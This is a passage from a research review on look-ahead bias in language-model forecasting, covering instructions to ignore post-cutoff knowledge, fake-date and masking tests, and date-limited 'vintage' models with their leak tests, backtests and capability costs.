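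Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the first instruction by making the model write something before it answers. With "Self-Recall", it states its cutoff in one short sentence. With "Question-Recall", it briefly lists relevant facts that were known by the cutoff, with their years. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer for the earlier date on counterfactual questions, which is a stricter standard than whether it changed its answer.

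| Instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Using both kinds of recall raised success by 9 to 20 percentage points, but the models still failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o perform much worse. Asai and colleagues suggest that this reasoning prompts the model to bring up relevant events from after the cutoff.

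The rates also depend heavily on the test setup. With the original instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 57% of these counterfactual questions in the test by Asai and colleagues, compared with 14% in the test by Gao and colleagues. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

They also built a test from 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each event had occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before it. The correct answer was always "no", which the model gave 72% of the time with the original instruction and 90% with both kinds of recall. An instruction that made the model say "no" more often regardless of the date would also have scored better. Including events from before the cutoff would have shown whether this happened.

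### Comparing instructed and real ignorance

A more direct test for forecasting is whether a model told to forget an outcome scores the same as one that never knew it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also audited search-engine date filters, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. 201 of the questions had resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the models should have scored about the same on both.

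Li and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. These appear to be the scores without the instruction, since the gaps they report with it are smaller. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly.

The remaining gap was larger for the three reasoning models (0.086) than for the other six (0.064). This is consistent with the finding that reasoning models give better counterfactual answers, because a model can be good at working out what people expected in the past and still give probabilities influenced by its memory.

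Reading the models' explanations would rarely have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues found that about 98% to 99% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the prompted date. One exception concerned whether a country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited votes by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that came after the date. In another case, a Gemini model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was justifying an outcome in its training data, but a careful forecaster could have given the same number for the same reason.

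Averages over many questions are more informative, provided the newer questions were not harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so difficulty explains little of the gap. The prompted date is a bigger concern, because it fell at most about 15 months before the older questions resolved but at least two years before the newer ones did. A model that obeyed the instruction would have had to forecast much further ahead on the newer questions.

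Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have known about, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the late-2024 questions probably came from memory, despite the instruction. This design separates memory from judgement on average, but it cannot show whether the model recalled an outcome or inferred it from something else it remembered.

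### Outcomes that nobody could have predicted

Sarkar and Vafa chose outcomes that good judgement could not have predicted, so that the model could get them right only from memory. They gave Llama 2 70B the opening remarks from 1,000 earnings calls. The calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, took place between September and November 2019. They told the model to consider only information up to the call and asked what risks the company would face in 2020.

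The model mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not yet exist, in 12.2% of its answers without the instruction and in 6.8% with it. The instruction therefore removed slightly less than half of the most obvious leaks.

They also looked for subtler traces by repeating the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019:

| Terms in the model's answer | Risks for 2019 | Risks for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
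| "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Either of these or "supply chain" | 19.7% | 26.6% |

Adding "supply chain" raises the difference between the years only from 5.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Most of that difference therefore came from answers that mentioned disease outright, and there is only weak evidence that the model drew on the pandemic's wider consequences.

In a second test, the model read biographies of the two leading candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022 and had to name the more likely winner, using only information from before election day. Even in races won by 0.5% to 2%, whose winners economists often treat as random, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. It may have recalled the results, or that one candidate later served in Congress. The biographies could also have revealed some winners if editors had updated them after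 the election.

If this kind of test finds no leak, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the model may remember outcomes the test did not cover. A mention of "COVID-19" in an answer about 2019 is nearly conclusive evidence of a leak, but it does not show how much the model's memory improves its forecasts on average.

### Changing only today's date

Two economists at the Bank of Russia designed a test that works for any period and needs no unpredictable event. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, gave a model the current US interest rate, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They wrote two versions of each prompt:

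- **Real date.** Today is 15 May 2005, the date the figures come from.
- **Fake date.** Today is 15 February 2030, with exactly the same figures.

Both versions forbade the model to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A model that followed this instruction would use the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should not depend on the date.

They collected 100 forecasts with each version, for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, and compared the two distributions. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

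The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually treated these as signs of a recession and forecast lower values for all three. When it gave the date as 2030, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its pessimistic forecasts using only the supplied figures, and each explanation looked reasonable by itself. But its different response to the same figures dated 2030 suggests that it was drawing on memories of 2008.

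A model can fail the test without knowing the outcome. The forbidden period includes the three years before the forecast, so a model could fail by using news that a forecaster in November 2008 would have had. Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the answers and found few references to anything after the forecast date.

In a second test, they let the model use everything up to the real date. All three models failed again, though a difference in this test can also come from legitimate background knowledge that the model has about 2008 but not about 2030. Some leaks were clear, such as an inflation forecast dated August 2008 in which Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

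A model might also respond to the date itself, for instance by associating 2030 with science fiction. To check this, the researchers set the cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the supposed date up to 2035. This usually changed the forecasts much less than switching between real and fake dates did, so sensitivity to dates explains only a small part of the result.

### Recalled figures and hidden names

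Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested for direct recall by asking for exact figures. The results depend on what else the prompt contains. When they supplied the S&P 500's two previous closing values, GPT-4o's average error was 0.50% before its training cutoff and 0.64% after it. The index seldom moves far in a day, so these similar errors do not rule out recall before the cutoff. The direction of the change is more revealing, because GPT-4o got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

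They then told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for US growth in each quarter. The effect depended on where they put the instruction. When it appeared only in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of quarters after 2010, the same rate as before 2010. Its accuracy was 40% after its real training cutoff, but that figure covers at most six quarters. When the instruction also appeared in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and was right on 69% of the rest. The refusals show that the model could partly follow the instruction, but not that it had lost access to the figures.

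Another approach is to leave the model's memory unchanged and hide what the text is about. Removing clues to the company and year should make the model less able to recall what happened next. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, places, dates and numbers from executives' opening remarks in earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It named Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. Its accuracy was 66% for large companies and 31% for small ones. In one case, it identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from remarks about wholesale backlogs, a retail division and design centres. Sarkar and Vafa had earlier found that GPT-4 could name the company in 70% of calls with the company's name removed, and in 61% with its products removed too.

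Masking works better on short texts. GPT-4o identified 7.5% of the largest companies from single masked headlines. This is five times the rate of random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

A leak occurs only if the model uses what it remembers about a company's later fortunes, so recognising the company is not a leak in itself. Given a month of masked headlines, the model identified 21% of companies before its training cutoff and 29% after it, though the second figure comes from only 133 cases. It could not have read the later headlines in training, so it must have recognised those companies from general knowledge of their business. The identification tests show that leaks are possible but do not measure how often they happen. A forecast may also be unsafe when the model cannot name the company, because recognising the industry or the state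 of the economy may be enough for a leak.

Heavier masking may also remove evidence that a forecaster needs, such as a company's industry. Sarkar and Vafa point out that "slow and steady" could mean something different for a manufacturer than for a technology company.

### What a model's answers can prove

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no instruction can make a model's forecast trustworthy if the model saw the outcome in training. The tester wants the answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at t0. The researchers prove that this answer cannot be inferred from the model's actual answers without further assumptions. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or the result of suppressing a remembered outcome. The same problem applies to a model that developers have retrained to forget, because the retraining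 may only have suppressed the information in its answers without removing it.

The proof applies when a tester has only answers about outcomes that the model may have seen. Li and colleagues partly avoid this situation by including outcomes that some models could not have seen. They can then estimate how much memory helps on average, but they cannot correct an individual forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) also proposes a way to diagnose the problem, using a statistical test of whether a model's apparent forecasting power depends on memorised material.

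Live forecasts offer another check. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were about as accurate as existing benchmarks when prompts placed it in the past, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. Memory of past inflation would produce this contrast, although inflation may also have been harder to predict in the live period.

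For some tasks, later knowledge makes no difference. A model should extract the same company names and reported figures from a 2007 document whether or not it knows about the 2008 crisis. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that asking it to list the document's risks is less safe, because knowing which dangers turned out to be real can affect which passages it treats as risks.

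## Models trained only on text from before a date

A model cannot recall an outcome that its training text never mentioned. Some researchers therefore filter the training text by date, so that they don't have to make the model forget later events. Economists usually call these models point-in-time or chronologically consistent. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) prefer the term "vintage" models, which they credit to Owain Evans.

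The method works only if the documents' dates are right and no later information gets in while developers build the model. They have to date every document, remove anything later editors added, train the model, and then tune it to follow instructions.

### Yearly series and historical models

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced two series of models, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT writes text, while ChronoBERT only converts text into numbers that other software can analyse. An early draft lists ChronoGPT at 124 million parameters (weights), but *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.5 billion and introduces a larger series, PIT. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced another yearly series.

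Other groups train models only on historical text. The largest such models in English include Talkie, from Levine and colleagues, and TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens for each version | Yearly, 2013–2024 |
| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion tokens in the full run | Yearly, 2013–2024 |
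| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, 1913–1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens, read about 2.6 times | 1913 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |

Two projects from October 2026 extend the idea to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese.

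Economists mainly use the yearly series to test whether news predicts share prices. The historical models could help test whether a model can make a discovery it has not read about. Levine and colleagues suggest testing this with inventions from just after Talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. They also cite Demis Hassabis, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

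### Dating and cleaning the text

For web pages, the safest date to use is the day a crawler saved the copy. Yan and colleagues filter their pages this way. A page written in the 1990s but crawled in 2015 goes only into the versions for 2015 and later, so earlier versions miss some text they could have included, but they contain nothing written after their cutoff dates. Kelly and colleagues describe the dates in their collection, FineWeb, as publication dates, but Yan and colleagues, who use a subset of FineWeb, say its dates record the crawl. If that is true of all of FineWeb, Kelly and colleagues' filter is safer than their description suggests.

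Old books have no crawl date, so developers rely on library catalogues to date them. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books that Harvard's library digitised. For a single book, the catalogue date is the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it may be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the 1913 filter if its series began early enough. Luo and colleagues found that this error had let information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 into their model.

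Even a small error rate lets in a lot of text. If 0.1% of TypewriterLM's corpus were misdated, that would be 54 million tokens, or roughly 500 books.

A correctly dated work can also contain later text, such as a modern introduction or footnotes. *Lüshi-1840* mentions a small Chinese model trained on texts dated before 1424. The model's developer later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents. Libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers. One model of nineteenth-century London English still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

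Transcription can introduce errors too. Conventional software makes many mistakes on old print. Newer systems based on language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

Luo and colleagues used fixed rules to delete web addresses, library stamps and publishers' details. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot short word sequences that seem too modern and used it to filter out whole documents, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

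### Training one model or many

Kelly and colleagues train a model on text in date order and save a copy after each year's text, which produces twelve versions from one run. The run for PIT-4B took about 28,000 hours of processor time. But the 2024 copy has had much more training than the 2013 copy, so a difference between them may come from the extra training rather than from knowledge of later years.

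Yan and colleagues train a new model from scratch for each year, using about the same amount of text each time. Each training run takes about 2,000 processor-hours, though the models are much smaller. The models are easier to compare because they differ mainly in the dates of their training text.

### Tuning without newer knowledge

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. People today or current models wrote most of the available examples, so tuning can add knowledge from after the chosen date even if the main training text was all from before it.

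Kelly and colleagues took existing examples and used a current model, gpt-5-nano, to remove those with facts that could go out of date. Most examples passed, including 94% of those in one large set of programming tasks. But a fact that never goes out of date can still be newer than a model's cutoff. The filter's instructions classify "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless, though that version of React, a tool for building websites, came out in 2022. Because the same rule applies to every year, the 2013 model could learn about it. A better filter would check whether each fact was already public at the model's own cutoff.

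Luo and colleagues take a stricter approach. They build each response from a passage printed before 1914, and a program rejects any response containing a word that is neither in the passage nor on a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Any numbers must also come from the passage. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them for knowledge from after 1913. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions for more responses, which gave them another 287,860 examples.

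Yan and colleagues apply the same rule to web pages from each year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes question-and-answer pairs, and a program discards any that contain words from outside the source, which leaves about 60,000 pairs for each year. The rule keeps out new names and numbers, but a 2025 model, Qwen3-4B, selects the pages and could favour subjects that later became important. This leak is probably minor compared with the leak from answers written freely by a current model.

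Levine and colleagues first tuned Talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and trained Talkie to produce the kind that scored well. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After tuning, the smaller version answered in the style of an online list. They hope to replace the modern judges with historical models.

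### Testing whether the cutoff holds

One check is to measure how much text about each period surprises the model. Surprise here means how little probability the model gave to the text, usually in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

When the score rises by 1, the model is giving each byte half as much probability on average. Levine and colleagues scored nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Yan and colleagues used company headlines and found a similar turning point at each model version's cutoff.

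A rise in surprise alone is weak evidence, because later events may be harder to predict from their wording. *Lüshi-1840* stresses the need for a control model trained on text about both periods. Luo and colleagues included one in a test of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the historical models but stayed flat or fell slightly for Llama 3.1, a modern model. Average surprise can still hide small leaks, since a model whose training text includes one book about the 1960s will still show high surprise for nearly everything else in that decade.

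A second check is to ask about particular events. Luo and colleagues gave each model a description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could explain and date correctly, and Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct detail beyond the description, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

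| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, tuned | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score for later events means little, because it could hardly recall anything from its own period. One rough correction is to divide the share of later events recalled by the share of earlier ones. By the relaxed standard, this gives:

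- Talkie: 0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7%
- TypewriterLM: 0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3.0%

These figures estimate the share of later events in each model's training text, assuming the model recalls leaked events as readily as legitimate ones. A model probably recalls leaked events less readily because they appear in fewer documents, so the true shares could be higher. But a model might also add a correct detail by guessing from the description, which would make the estimates too high.

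The strict test found no leaks in Talkie, but Talkie's developers had already seen that the model had learned about the division of Germany. A test based on a list of events can therefore miss leaks. Luo and colleagues add that no such test would detect social values from after the cutoff date.

### Whether backtest gains survive

If a model predicts share prices only because it memorized them in training, a model trained only on earlier text should fail to predict them. Yan and colleagues tested this with 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. The models classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and the researchers compared these labels with the next day's return. One run used the model version from the year before each headline, such as the 2017 version for 2018 headlines, and the other used the 2024 version for all of them.

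The Sharpe ratio measures a portfolio's average return relative to how much the return varies, so a higher ratio is better. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The figures in basis points show how much the next day's return rose when the model's verdict improved by one standard deviation.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, previous year's version | Sharpe ratio, 2024 version | Effect on return, previous year's version | Effect on return, 2024 version |
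|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned | 3.20 | 3.65 | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
| PIT-4B, base | 3.37 | 3.52 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| PIT-4B, tuned | 0.86 | 1.46 | 5.9 | 9.7 |

For the two stronger models, 86% and 91% of the effect on returns remained after the switch, so most of it did not depend on later knowledge. The rest may come from look-ahead bias, or the 2024 versions may be better at interpreting headlines. Yan and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely, because each DatedGPT version had the same amount of training and PIT's results were stable from year to year.

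They also report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT. To calculate it, they put the dated verdict and the difference between the two verdicts into one regression. Leaving out the terms for each company and day, it is:

return = β₁ × dated + β₂ × (2024 − dated)

They take a positive β₂ as evidence of look-ahead bias. But the same equation can be written as:

return = (β₁ − β₂) × dated + β₂ × 2024

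β₂ is the weight on the 2024 model's verdict when the regression includes both verdicts. Two models that each misjudge some headlines would normally both get a positive weight, even if neither was trained on later text. Running the regression with a second dated model in place of the 2024 version would show how much of the premium arises this way. Until then, the 4.7 basis point difference in the table is a better guide to the size of the bias.

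Other backtests suggest that the bias is small for share prices. In one, He and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 with their date-limited approach and 4.90 with Meta's Llama. Kelly and colleagues used their models to convert news from 2014 to May 2020 into numbers and built monthly portfolios from them. The Sharpe ratios were roughly 1.0 to 1.5 for PIT-4B and about 0.7 for ChronoGPT. The tuned yearly versions did better than the final version used for every year, although that version had read text from the whole period. However, because the test covers so few years, each ratio has a margin of error of about 0.8.

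These results may not apply to other forecasts. A model is unlikely to have memorized how one company's shares moved on an ordinary day, but it has probably memorized who won an election.

### The cost in capability

Date-limited models are much weaker than the models that people normally use for forecasting. Kelly and colleagues argue that they can nevertheless come close to ordinary models of similar size, and that most of the remaining gap comes from scale. They tested the 2024 versions on seven sets of common-sense and comprehension questions:

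| Model | Date-limited | Average of seven tests | Everyday physical reasoning | Easy school science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Yes | 48.9% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| PIT-1.5B | Yes | 53.8% | 76.1% | 49.5% |
| PIT-4B | Yes | 58.1% | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 58.5% | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 69.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |

More text and more parameters clearly helped. PIT-4B nearly matched Gemma 3 4B on physical reasoning but trailed it by 27 points on school science. On average, it was no better than a Gemma model a quarter of its size. Gemma's developers also used different text and methods, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the date limit.

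DatedGPT isolates the effect of the cutoff better, because its versions have the same size and amount of training. The tuned 2013 version averaged 39.4% across seven tests, and the tuned 2024 version averaged 41.8%. An earlier cutoff by itself therefore lowers scores only slightly, at least within this period. Poor tuning explains some of the weakness of other dated models. When Yan and colleagues retuned the 2024 version of PIT on their own examples, its average rose from 40.3% to 44.0%.

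All of these models are still too weak for serious forecasting. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the tuned DatedGPT versions scored about 23% to 24%, no better than guessing. Ordinary models of similar size scored only slightly better, so the main problem is their small size. Training a much larger model for every cutoff year would be expensive.

For historical models, the supply and quality of text matter more. Levine and colleagues trained a modern "twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie performed about as well as the twin on language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The researchers suspect that bad transcriptions and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained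 on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Modern tests also put historical models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote common-sense questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%. The modern model Qwen3-4B still scored much higher, but its score fell from 66% to 54%.

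Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a large improvement on Talkie, but the original ChatGPT is four years old.

Because of this weakness, a model's success is more informative than its failure. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduces versions of ChronoGPT that follow instructions, accepts the loss of performance and presents them as "a conservative lower bound". If a weak model with no later knowledge can predict returns, a stronger one could presumably do at least as well. If the weak model fails, the information may have been missing at the time, or the model may have been unable to use it.

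The same problem would affect Hassabis's test. A model trained on text up to 1911 might fail to find general relativity because the evidence was insufficient or because the model is bad at physics. A modern twin could help distinguish these explanations. If the twin was trained on text about relativity and still can't work through the mathematics, the historical model's failure is weak evidence about what was discoverable in 1911. If the historical model succeeded, researchers would need to search its training text for misdated books on relativity.

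### Why these models still need dated search

A model trained only on text from before a date can still get later information by searching the live web. FutureSearch gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training text ended in mid-2025. That text could not include the winner of New York's mayoral election that November, but a live web search about the campaign would reveal it. A model with a 1913 cutoff would have the same problem. Ye and colleagues therefore describe date-limited training and their own frozen archive as complementary, since the training keeps later information out of the model and the archive keeps it out of the search results.

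An archive limited to documents from before t0 could also supply news from after a dated model's training data ends. If t0 is 1 November 2018, for example, the latest safe version in a yearly series has training data that ends in December 2017, so it lacks the ten months before the forecast. A small model might not use this news well, however. DatedGPT and PIT-4B can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, which has to cover the question, the evidence and the answer.

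Dated models could be more useful inside the search tool. A 2014 version of ChronoBERT could rank documents from 2015 without the later associations that a newer embedding model brings in. For a forecast set in 2015, the model that reads the documents has to be dated as well, because a current model's training data could include the outcome. A current model could read the documents only for outcomes after its own training cutoff, and a 2014 ranking model would be badly out of date for the recent archive those forecasts need.
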